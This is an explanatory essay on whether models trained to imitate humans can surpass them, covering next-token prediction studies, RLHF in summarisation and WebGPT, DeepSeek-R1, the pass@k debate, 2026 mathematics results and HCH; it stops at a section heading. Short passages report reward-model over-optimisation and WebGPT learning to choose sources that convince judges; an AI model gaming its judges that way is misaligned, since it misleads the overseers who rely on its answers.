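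When a model reaches human ability, some changes to its weights would still lower the loss, so training continues to favour them. Whether training finds those changes depends on the network's size, design and data. The objective also does not determine how the model makes its predictions. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander points out that a child may learn addition partly by predicting what the teacher will say next, but that someone doing a sum is just adding.

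### People against small models

People have sometimes assumed that humans predict text better than language models. A 2020 presentation put human perplexity at about 12, compared with 20.5 for GPT-3. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, and a value of 12 means being as uncertain as when choosing among 12 equally likely options. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, traced the human figure to a study that had asked people how human various sentences looked and then extrapolated a curve far beyond its data.

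In a more direct test, sixty people guessed each next token in passages from the web, seeing the right answer after every guess. Across 18,530 guesses, they were right 29% of the time on average, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time. A model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant. Practice made little difference. The seven people who guessed more than 500 tokens, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%. Some of the gap probably came from the unfamiliar way that tokens divide up words, since the gap shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole-word tokens.

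Guessing the likeliest token is not quite what models train to do, so Shlegeris and colleagues also estimated human perplexity. Nobody can state probabilities for 50,000 possible tokens. But suppose a person thinks that token x is r(x) times as likely as the true token y. Since all the probabilities add up to one, the person's probability for the true token must be

h(y) = 1 / Σₓ r(x)

where the sum includes y itself, with r(y) = 1. The researchers showed people pairs of tokens, one real and one chosen by a small GPT-2 model, and asked how likely each was to be the real one. They needed only about ten alternatives per passage, because they picked mostly likely tokens and reweighted the answers to correct for this. On this measure too, people did worse than the small GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters. The exact figure is unreliable, partly because some players found the scoring confusing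 and people are bad at putting numbers on their confidence.

These small models were better than people at predicting the next token, but people wrote far more coherent text. Writing well takes only one reasonable continuation, while predicting well means giving sensible probabilities to all of them, including features of the text that no reader would care about. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the models may have predicted better because they can store more general knowledge than a person, and that a good next-token predictor may still be bad at planning.

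### What a perfect predictor would write

If you ask a perfect predictor to continue a weak student's essay, it will continue it with the kinds of mistakes that student makes. Predicting those mistakes may take great ability, but the reader will not benefit from that ability. Similarly, when Maia-2 imitates beginners at chess, it keeps its chess knowledge but plays like a beginner.

A user can also choose a prompt that the author could not have continued. If a model had learned to complete the list of primes, a user could type in a product without knowing its factors and get them from the model, although the person who wrote the list could not have factored the product. A user could also describe an experiment that nobody has run and add the heading "Results". *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* suggests telling the model that a game between two Stockfish engines follows, giving it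 the opening moves, and playing whatever move it predicts next. In all these cases the answer comes after the question on the page, but the author already had it or got it from an experiment or a machine. A model that was superhuman at predicting such text would therefore give the user superhuman output.

It is unclear how often real models learn such abilities. Even the chess network trained on Stockfish's evaluation of every legal move remained weaker than Stockfish, and a model trained only on finished games gets much less information from each position.

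The answer also depends on whether a model reasons best internally, before it predicts what a person would write, or by writing out the reasoning it predicts from a person. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay proposed asking a model for the outcome of a news story, then asking it to predict a person reasoning step by step about the outcome. If the second answer is usually better, a good part of the model's useful ability depends on imitating human reasoning. Its output could still be better than any one person's, but it would be less surprising if its abilities stayed close to what people have put into writing.

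### Asking for a better author

The pseudonymous writer Janus describes base models as simulators. The prompt sets up a situation, and the model generates what happens next, including what any characters say. A model that writes a stupid character is therefore not necessarily stupid itself. Yudkowsky objects to the word "simulator" because he expects that working out exactly who is speaking takes more ability than speaking like them. Both views imply that a better prompt may improve the same model's output, so people have tried to make models write as if the author were an expert.

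The reason this works only up to a point is easy to see if we write the prediction as an average over possible authors a:

P(text | prompt) = Σₐ P(a | prompt) × P(text | prompt, a)

Suppose that 5% of the people who write about a subject are experts, and that 80% of the experts and 10% of everyone else describe themselves as experts. Among those who do, experts make up

0.05 × 0.8 / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 30%

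so a good predictor that reads "I am an expert" will usually continue like somebody who isn't one. If the prompt also contains an opening paragraph of a quality that 90% of experts and 5% of the others would reach, the figure rises to 88%. A careless mistake in the prompt pushes it the other way. Examples of good work are therefore often better evidence than a claim to be good.

Prompting can raise a model's performance from that of the average author towards that of the best by selecting among authors who exist. Exceeding the best author requires a prompt that makes a still better one plausible. A commenter on *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* imagined a prompt introducing an extensively verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had proved at the time. The model might then write a valid proof if it predicted that one would appear online some day and could find it. But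 the internet contained many false proofs and no true one, so for a model that could not find a valid proof, the best prediction would be another false one.

There is also a safety problem. *Conditioning Predictive Models* proposes trying to get useful work from a model by having it predict capable humans, but warns that it might predict other AI systems instead. The more impressive the text a prompt calls for, the more likely it is that an AI wrote it, especially now that so much online text comes from language models. If the model is imitating an AI system, we can't assume that its output reflects human motives.

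Chopra (2026), in *Modern LLMs have tiny GPTs hidden inside them*, examined a related hypothesis from a series of LessWrong posts that includes *Implications Of Predicting The Next Token* (May 2026). The hypothesis is that a model could reduce its loss by learning how other language models write, because so much of the internet is now machine-written. Chopra gave GPT-2 and a newer model, Qwen3, the beginnings of texts that GPT-2 had written from 12 recent headlines, and compared how they continued. The title gives Chopra's conclusion, but this was a quick exploratory study of two models. Even a model that imitates GPT-2 well might only have picked up its style from the prompt.

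### Can a copy learn for years?

Human experts can develop new knowledge as well as use what they already know. A group of scientists who worked in isolation for a century would probably develop new fields of science. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2026 that a language model with fixed weights cannot copy this kind of learning. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Byrnes has in mind a demanding form of it, in which each new idea becomes the basis for others.

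Byrnes's main example is a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, trained to predict the moves of another program as that program learns a video game. The program starts with random play and changes its own weights over a million steps. Developers then freeze the transformer's weights. Byrnes expects the transformer to play about as well as the program did after those million steps, but not to keep improving over the next ten million moves as the program would have. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could keep improving, because it could consider every possible learning program, including the right one. A frozen transformer would have to reproduce millions of weight changes using only its activations, the temporary numbers it computes as it reads.

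A model may be able to imitate a person as they are today and as they would be after a month of studying a branch of mathematics. But according to Byrnes, it can't imitate the learning itself in a way that would also work for years spent building a field nobody has written about.

Byrnes imagines removing linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a model's training data. The model then gets linear algebra textbooks in its context window, the text it can read at one time, and has to answer hard questions that go beyond them. Byrnes predicts that it would fail. Someone who has never heard of a matrix has to learn several ideas in order before a sentence about eigenvectors makes sense. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and within a pass information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. If understanding eigenvectors takes more successive steps than there are layers,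 the model cannot finish in one pass, and it starts again at the first layer for the next token. A person would spend weeks with the books and use what they had already learned to understand what they read next.

Nobody has run this experiment.

### Notes, caches and new weights

Commenters on Byrnes's argument mainly replied that a model can write things down. It might work out in one pass that a matrix represents a transformation of space, write that in its notes, and start from there in later passes. A network with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can in principle carry out up to a million layer-steps in sequence. Byrnes answered that the textbooks already contain such explanations, so the notes only add more text that the model still has to understand from the beginning for every token.

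Transformers also keep a cache of activations from earlier tokens, which one commenter compared to updated weights. The cache helps less than it might, because each layer can use only cached results that have passed through no more layers than its own input. Only the chosen token returns to the bottom layer, and a choice among 100,000 tokens carries at most about 17 bits. But a sequence of tokens can carry much more, and training with rewards might teach a model to write explanations that suit its own early layers, or to try another explanation when one fails. Byrnes has not ruled out such an explanation for linear algebra.

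Another commenter argued that the problem lies in the transformer, not in imitation. A transformer with the same weights has the same number of layers however it was trained, while a recurrent network, which passes an internal state from each step to the next, has no such limit. One reader trained a small recurrent network to imitate a rule for learning which of several slot machines pays best. The examples were 50 steps long, but the network kept learning until step 100. This shows that imitation can pass on a simple way of learning, though that is a long way from inventing a science. Byrnes makes a broader claim and thinks that training with rewards will not teach a model with fixed weights to learn like this either.

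However, the weights do not have to stay fixed. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) surveys methods that let a model change its parameters, or a separate writable state, while people are using it. In February 2026, Sakana AI presented a network that reads a document and immediately produces a small set of weight changes for a language model. Byrnes did not count this as continual learning in the demanding sense, because absorbing a document is different from building new ideas on it.

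*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that most jobs do not need the demanding sense. Suppose a model can read a million tokens at a time, needs half of that space for its current task, and writes 1,000 tokens of lasting notes after each of ten tasks a day. It could work for 50 days before the space for notes ran out, and by then its developer might have released a better model that could take over the notes and shorten them. The essay accepts that real gains in intelligence would come only with each new model, so it leaves Byrnes's claim about a single frozen model mostly intact. It disputes how much that claim matters if developers retrain every few months.

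Recent experiments suggest that notes and weight changes are good for different things. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. The model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about finance, and then about biology. A method that only rewrote the model's instructions improved its finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after the biology stage. Self-distillation, in which the model learned each new subject while staying close to its own earlier answers, was the only method that left the model at or above its starting level in all three areas.

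The ranking of methods changed when the task was to learn facts that had recently changed on Wikipedia. Self-distillation damaged the model's knowledge of facts that had stayed the same, lowering its score on them from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. With rewritten instructions, the model learned the most new facts but lost some old ones. Reinforcement learning gave the largest gain of any method that changed the weights, up to 6.2 percentage points, without the same damage. The study used one fairly small model and only subjects that people already understood. It is evidence that no current method handles every kind of change well, but it did not test whether a model can develop a new field.

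### Mathematics as a test

Mathematics comes closer to testing that. When Byrnes made the argument, he cited a view among mathematicians that language models had not produced useful new conceptual frameworks. AI systems have since solved some of the best-known open problems, mostly after training with rewards. Their success is therefore weak evidence about imitation alone, though it is relevant to the broader claim about models with fixed weights.

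*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* reports a distinction by Grant Sanderson, who makes educational videos about mathematics, between three ways for an AI to solve an open problem. "Grinding" produces a very long proof that works but explains little. "Connecting" brings in an idea from another area, as an AI did with the unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs among a given number of points can be exactly one unit apart. "Constructing" means building a new body of theory to attack the problem. Byrnes's argument allows for grinding and connecting, since both can use concepts that were in the training data. A model that constructed a deep new theory in its notes and then reasoned fluently with it, without any change to its weights, would be strong evidence against him. We can't infer from a problem's fame which of the three methods an AI used to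 solve it.

Still, the successes make Byrnes's limit look less important in practice. When a commenter raised programming tasks that take a person eight hours, Byrnes replied that somebody who had read two billion lines of code could do them without learning anything new. Something similar may be true of mathematics. If so, a frozen model doesn't need the kind of learning Byrnes describes to solve problems that generations of mathematicians failed to solve, and it can exceed human ability even if he is right.

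Byrnes also accepted that a system which retrains on its own work would be a true continual learner, but he doubted that language models could invent useful concepts this way without outside help. When a commenter pointed to a new system that had made progress in mathematics, Byrnes noted that it relied on a proof-checking program, which human mathematicians did without for most of history. A safety plan that needs copies of researchers to work for the equivalent of decades may therefore have to retrain them on their own discoveries. With each round, less of the copies' behavior would come from imitating the original people, which would weaken the argument that the copies share human motives.

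## What do language models gain when rewards replace demonstrations?

To train a language model with rewards, developers need a way to score its text. They can ask people which of two answers is better, or set problems whose answers a program can check. Either way, they normally start from a model that already imitates people, so researchers can compare the model before and after reward training, and compare both versions with the people they learned from.

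### Summaries of Reddit posts

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, ran this comparison on posts from Reddit, a discussion website where people often end a long post with a short summary of it. They fine-tuned models to imitate about 120,000 of these summaries. They then paid people to choose the better of two summaries of the same post, and trained a reward model, which gives each summary a score r, to predict the choices. Its loss for each pair is

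−ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

so a summary that scores one point higher than another should win 73% of the time. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to make the imitator write summaries that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for departing from the imitator's original probabilities.

| Model | How often judges preferred it to the human summary |
|---|---|
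| Imitation only, 13 billion parameters | 43% |
| Trained with rewards, 1.3 billion parameters | 61% |
| Trained with rewards, 6.7 billion parameters | about 70%, or 65% after correcting for length |

The model trained to imitate human-written summaries was ten times the size of the smallest reward-trained model but still did worse. It also did worse than the people who wrote the summaries, even though it ran at temperature zero, a setting that had been enough to lift chess models above the weak players they copied.

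The Reddit users who wrote these summaries were not trying very hard, however. They were writing for other Reddit users, while the judges followed detailed instructions about what makes a good summary. To test imitation fairly, Stiennon and colleagues would have had to spend as many hours collecting careful demonstrations as they spent collecting judgements, which they say they could not afford. The human benchmark can also be very low for news articles. The "human summaries" in a standard news dataset are highlights from the news sites, and judges preferred the first three sentences of the article to them. T5, a model trained only to imitate the highlights, scored 5.92 out of 7 on these articles, while the highlights scored 5.54.

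### Answering questions with a web browser

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) has a better human benchmark, because the demonstrators used the same browser as the model and worked to much the same criteria as the judges. The browser was text-only, with commands for searching, following links and quoting passages, and the researchers asked GPT-3 to use it to write answers with references. Most questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The researchers collected about 6,000 demonstrations for behaviour cloning and 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers, and used most of the comparisons to train a reward model.

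Researchers used the reward model for reinforcement learning and for a simpler method called best-of-n, which leaves the imitator's weights unchanged. In best-of-n, the imitator writes n answers to the same question, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

| 175-billion-parameter model | Preferred to the imitator | Preferred to the demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
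| Imitation only | – | roughly 37% (estimate) |
| Reinforcement learning | 58% | roughly 45% (estimate) |
| Imitation with best-of-64 | 68% | 56% |

The two estimates are not from the paper. They assume that preferences follow the same formula as the reward model's scores. Best-of-64 has odds of 68 to 32 against the imitator and 56 to 44 against the demonstrators, so the imitator's odds against the demonstrators would be about 0.6 to 1. If that is roughly right, the imitator was worse than the people it copied, and selecting among its answers raised performance above theirs. Nakano and colleagues did not expect imitation alone to produce answers preferred over the demonstrators' more than 50% of the time, although they said it might if the imitator was less noisy than the demonstrators.

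Part of the advantage comes from the number of attempts. The model wrote 64 answers for every one that a demonstrator wrote, and a person who wrote 64 and kept the best would presumably improve too. If the reward model and the judges always agreed, the answer it picked from 64 would beat a fresh answer from the same model 98% of the time, but it did so only 68% of the time. Some of the apparent benefit of rewards in early tests came from a badly tuned imitator. Choosing a better sampling temperature and number of passes through the demonstrations closed much of the gap between imitation and reinforcement learning.

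### The judge's ceiling

Judging is often easier than demonstrating. Someone who has just read a post can usually tell which of two summaries leaves out the main point, even if their own summary would have been worse than both. Developers can also make judging easier. In WebGPT, the judges mainly had to check whether the quoted passages supported each claim, not whether the claim was true, which could take expert knowledge to find out.

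The judge does not have to be very accurate, either. If judges pick the better of two answers only 55% of the time, the reward model will still learn, after enough comparisons, to score the better answer about 0.2 points higher, and training will move the policy in the right direction. If they pick it 45% of the time, perhaps because the worse answer sounds more confident, training will move the policy in the wrong direction just as reliably. A policy can therefore become much better than its judges at the task, but only in respects where they pick the better answer more often than not.

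People often disagreed in the summary experiments. Two paid judges agreed on 72% of pairs, and two of the researchers agreed on 73%. Taking the majority choice of three judges raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. A group can therefore judge better than its members, for the same reason that voting helps chess models.

The reward model introduces errors because it is trained on a limited number of human choices. Stiennon and colleagues optimised summarisation policies against an early reward model to different degrees. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, the predicted scores kept rising while people liked the summaries less, and eventually the scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. The reward models were also biased towards longer summaries. When someone had improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the improved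 version about three-quarters of the time, while the larger reward model scored it higher about two-thirds of the time.

WebGPT's training could teach a model to choose sources that will convince the judge. Nakano and colleagues saw early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept a question's assumptions, and they expected the problem to get worse with more capable models. They mention debate, in which models look for evidence on both sides, as a possible remedy. A model trained to imitate honest people is less likely to develop this fault, so using rewards to improve performance gives up some of the safety advantage of imitation.

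### Rewards for answers that a program can check

Once somebody has written down the numerical answer to a competition mathematics problem, a model's answer can be checked without a human judge. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used such problems to test how far a model could get without demonstrations of reasoning. Its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model made by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without the usual fine-tuning on worked solutions.

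For each problem, the model writes a group of attempts, each with its reasoning followed by an answer. A program gives an attempt a reward for a correct answer and for using the required format, and nothing for the quality of the reasoning. Each attempt then gets an "advantage":

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

If 4 of 16 attempts at a problem are correct, and only the reward for correctness (1 or 0) is counted, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt therefore has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the correct attempts more probable and those of the wrong attempts less probable. If all 16 attempts are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

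On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, the model's average score rose from 15.6% before this training to 77.9% after it. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised the score to 86.7%. Both scores are far above the average for human contestants. During training, the model's reasoning grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to recheck earlier steps without being rewarded for doing so.

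Guo and colleagues skipped demonstrations because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model explored. The result is consistent with this suspicion but doesn't establish it, since the base model had already been trained on a vast amount of human mathematics. Its training data probably also included some machine-written reasoning, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages in it contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models.

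R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. To make the released model, R1, DeepSeek brought demonstrations back, starting with a few thousand readable examples, and added a reward for staying in one language. That reward kept the model's reasoning closer to what people would write but slightly lowered performance.

### Did the base model already have the ability?

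It is tempting to conclude that the rewards taught R1-Zero new mathematics. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that training of this kind mostly makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already find. They compared base models with reward-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, using a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

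pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

for that problem, and the benchmark score is the average over all problems.

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem on a test. After training with rewards, it has an 80% chance on 70% of the problems and no chance on the rest.

| Attempts at each problem | Base model | After training with rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 56% |
| 10 | 40% | 70% |
| 100 | 99% | 70% |

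Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossover in practice. The reward-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models solved more problems when given enough attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. The base models also assigned reasonable probabilities to the trained models' reasoning, which suggests that they could already produce it. By contrast, distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger teacher, enabled a model to solve problems that it previously could not solve even with many attempts.

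In the DeepSeek paper, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 47.0% on AIME after large-scale reinforcement learning, while the same base model scored 72.6% after training only to imitate R1's written solutions. The small model gained more from imitating a stronger model than from reinforcement learning, much as the chess network that copied Stockfish became far stronger than the ones that copied people.

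One reply to Yue and colleagues is that a model given many attempts may reach a correct answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random has a 64% chance of hitting the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counted an attempt as a success only if the answer was correct and a second model accepted the reasoning. On AIME problems, the reward-trained model then stayed ahead of the base model however many attempts they had. But Yue and colleagues had checked some of the base models' solutions to very hard problems and found sound reasoning in most cases, so guessing is probably not the whole explanation.

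Another reply is that the training runs were too short or too narrow. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, which included logic puzzles, science and programming as well as mathematics. It learned to solve some kinds of problem that the starting model failed at on every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. On some mathematics tests where the starting model was already good, the trained model solved no more problems, or fewer, when both were given many attempts, as Yue and colleagues would predict. The starting model had already been trained to imitate R1's solutions, so this experiment does not show what rewards alone would add to a base model.

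The choice of problems matters because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 has only a 1.6% chance of containing a success. A curriculum, which introduces harder problems as the model improves, can raise that chance. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that such training can take a model beyond what its base model can do. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) changes the reward instead. It found that the standard method mostly reinforces solutions that were already probable. It also found that giving extra credit for improbable correct solutions raises the number of theorems a model can prove when given many attempts.

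I think the dispute matters less for long tasks than it may seem to. Suppose a proof needs 20 correct steps and a base model gets each one right half the time. It completes the proof about once in a million attempts. If training with rewards raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it succeeds 36% of the time. The base model could already do every step, and training only made each one more reliable, but in practice only the trained model can prove the theorem. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so saying that a solution was "already in" the base model means little unless someone could have found it there.

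Finding a correct answer among many attempts also requires a way to recognise it. A user who gets 100 different answers to a medical question cannot benefit from the correct one without knowing which it is. In mathematics, a proof checker can pick out the correct attempt, so pass@k comes much closer to measuring an ability people can use.

### The case for learning from experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that imitation can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level but probably cannot, on its own, achieve superhuman intelligence across many important subjects. New theorems and technologies are by definition absent from human data, and the supply of good human data is running out. Silver and Sutton want agents that learn over long periods from the consequences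 of their own actions. One of their examples is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated another 100 million by working with a proof checker.

Silver and Sutton's argument applies to human judges as well as human demonstrators. If an expert rates a plan without seeing the results of carrying it out, the system cannot discover a better plan that the expert undervalues. They call this an "impenetrable ceiling". They propose rewards based on measured results, such as a student's exam score, and people's feedback would help decide which measurements count. They also doubt that human reasoning is the best kind to copy. A system that imitated the thinking of people a few thousand years ago might have explained the physical world in terms of spirits, and it would have needed experiments to find out that this was wrong.

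The claim is about imitation "in isolation", which few people building language models rely on. After interviewing Sutton in September 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that imitation and reinforcement learning complement each other, since a model that has learned from human text succeeds often enough for rewards to work. The experiments in StarCraft and Minecraft support this, and so does R1-Zero, which would probably never have solved its first competition problem if it had started from random weights. Steven Byrnes, who doubts that frozen language models can develop new fields, raised a different objection. He thinks agents of the kind Silver and Sutton describe could become very capable, but that nobody knows how to write a reward function that would make them care about people, and that the essay's suggestions would not achieve this.

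Sutton has since co-founded Oak Lab, a company that aims to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he estimates that language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence, which gives them a larger role than calling them a dead end would.

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is the more direct test because it aims to use no human data. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that investors value the company at $5 billion and that it hopes to reach superintelligence with the methods that worked in games. In June 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) reported that it had arranged to use Google's computers to build reinforcement-learning "superlearners". Money, staff and computing power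 do not show that the method works outside games. AlphaGo Zero showed that a system can learn without human examples when it has exact rules and can play millions of games. Ineffable would have to show that a system can also do this for problems that have neither exact rules nor a way to practice millions of times.

### The mathematics results of 2026

Systems first trained to imitate human text have gone past human achievements in mathematics. In May 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the company came across the disproof while evaluating an unreleased model. The paper also presents ten further results, on problems where nobody had made progress on the main question for at least a decade.

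A much larger release followed on 6 October. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 722 papers on 372 open problems. The model had fully solved 63% of the problems and special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had given it about 4,000 problems, so it produced a result on roughly 9% of them and a full solution to about 6%. Among the results are:

- a proof that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros with real part above 7/8, where earlier methods could exclude only a thin sliver;
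- a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions;
- a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard even to solve approximately.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis itself.

To measure how unusual this was, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved within six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when at most four were resolved in any year. The ranking favours famous problems, which may not be the most important ones, but it keeps AI companies from choosing the list. The paper also used the ranking to test the suspicion that AI systems mainly search for counterexamples, which might take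 more patience than insight. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of people's results from the previous decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share in OpenAI's release, 78 out of 372.

These results clearly exceed human level in two of its four meanings, the average demonstrator and the best demonstrator. No mathematician had solved these problems or has ever solved so many famous ones in half a year. The results also exceed the third, what the whole profession had managed by 2026. They do not show that the systems exceed the fourth, everything humanity could do with unlimited time, since people might eventually have found the same proofs.

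The systems also cannot reliably solve whatever problems people give them. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* tested AI systems on 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, chosen for interest and difficulty. Each system had a budget of $300 per problem to settle them in Lean, a proof-checking language. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%.

### Pretraining, rewards or time to think?

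OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the October results to "an internal frontier model" without separating the contributions of text prediction, rewards, and computation while the model was working on a problem, though the results give some clues.

Pretraining seems to have supplied many of the ideas. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite technique, which replaces a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. Sauer had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended that work in another. OpenAI's model used the technique and both papers to solve two problems that Sauer thought could not be further apart. The paper on the zeta function, by its own account, also largely makes two existing methods compatible. A person who knew both methods could in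 principle have done this, but a model that has read almost all of mathematics has many more such pairs to try. Part of its advantage is therefore breadth, which imitation alone can provide.

The Unique Games proof looks less like a recombination. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes messages from Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for many years. Moshkovitz found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help and described its central construction, a new kind of error-correcting code, as "some alien craziness". That was her first reaction, on the night of the release, and the construction may look more familiar after people have studied it. If it doesn't, it will be hard to say the model copied the proof from people. The construction would also be a candidate for the kind of new concept that Byrnes doubts a frozen model can build, although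 it is much less than a new field.

The results took less computation at the time of use than one might expect. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of them came from a single prompt to a single agent. Leech and colleagues put the average at about three hours of the computation that ordinary ChatGPT Pro users get, very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000 per result. The zeta function result came from a different procedure and probably took much more. The $300 allowance in FrontierMath Erdős falls within the average cost range, yet GPT-6 Astra solved few of the problems. The comparison is loose because the problems were different and Adamczewski and Bloom had picked hard ones, but it suggests that a budget of this size is not enough without the right model or problem.

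The contribution of rewards is the hardest for outsiders to measure. R1-Zero offers the clearest evidence, because its scores before and after reinforcement learning came from the same base model. Rewards raised the score by 62 percentage points, and voting among several attempts added 9 more. These two gains can't be cleanly separated, because the rewards also taught the model to write longer reasoning and check its own work. Part of the 62-point gain therefore came from extra computation that the base model had not learned to use.

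Separating the three for the October results would require giving the base model the same problems and the same budget, then running its attempts through a proof checker. If the base model solved a fair number of the problems, imitation with a good filter could go far beyond human achievements. If it solved almost none, a safety plan that rules out training with rewards would give up most of this ability.

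## What is HCH, and how much could a tree of humans do in principle?

A developer who rules out training with rewards could still try to get more from imitation by having many copies of one person work together. HCH is an idealised version of this, with perfect copies and no limit on their number. Nobody could build it, but some training methods aim to approximate it, so its abilities matter for what those methods could achieve.

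### Copies that consult copies

*Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, 2018; first published in 2016) describes a hypothetical person, Hugh, who has a machine that answers every question exactly as he would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested the name, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". Christiano considered HCH the best way so far to specify precisely what a person's "enlightened judgment" would be.

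The research organisation Ought studied how to divide up thinking. In its paper *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, each person has 15 minutes to work on a question. Someone who has to multiply 351 by 5,019 might ask three copies of themselves for 300 × 5,019, 50 × 5,019 and 1 × 5,019, then add the answers. Each copy can split its own question further.

The recursion stops only if Hugh's way of working makes it stop. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, nobody ever does any work. One commenter on Christiano's post describes a method that finishes. Given a mathematical conjecture, Hugh might notice that it would follow from three simpler statements and ask a copy to prove each one. The copies do the same until they reach statements they can prove directly. A copy can also report that it made no progress.

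Circular questions cause a deeper problem. If Hugh always repeats whatever the machine says, a machine that always answers "yes" and one that always answers "no" both fit the definition. Another commenter worried about an answer that would persuade any Hugh who read it to give the same answer. Christiano agreed that HCH has more than one solution in such cases and that somebody would have to rule out the bad ones.

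How much HCH can do also depends on who Hugh is and how much time each copy gets. The clock has to stop while a person waits for replies, or the whole tree would have to finish within the top person's 15 minutes. Real people would keep thinking while waiting, so Ought prefers to hand the rest of the task to a new worker, who sees only the notes.

Copies can also work in a relay, with each one asking the next to continue from its notes. In *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, Zhu (2018) argues that if a tree can reproduce one person thinking for a long time, it can reproduce a team of such people, then a company made of teams, and eventually the mental work of an economy the size of the United States.

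### What the copies can pass on

In weak HCH, a copy receives a question and returns an answer, both short enough for a person to read. The copies could not even sort a list of a million items, because the list would be too long to give to the first copy.

Strong HCH adds pointers, labels that stand for stored data. A person who sees the question "What is #1 times #2?" can open #1 and #2 or pass them on unopened. Somebody summarising a book could see its first few sentences and a pointer to the rest. Strong HCH also lets a person ask a copy follow-up questions. Each reply comes with a pointer to the copy's state, so the person can return to an earlier point in the conversation and ask something else. Nobody can save a real person's state, so Ought would again use new workers who read the same notes.

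According to Zhu, most people use "HCH" for the weak version, but Christiano came to use it for the strong one.

Christiano also defines versions that somebody could build. In one, a prediction algorithm predicts what Hugh would say after consulting that same algorithm. This version cannot be more capable than the predictor, and Christiano's intuition was that it would probably be less capable. The idealised tree consists of perfect copies of Hugh, so a poor predictor of Hugh would not gain the tree's abilities by consulting itself.

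### Two million people and one formula

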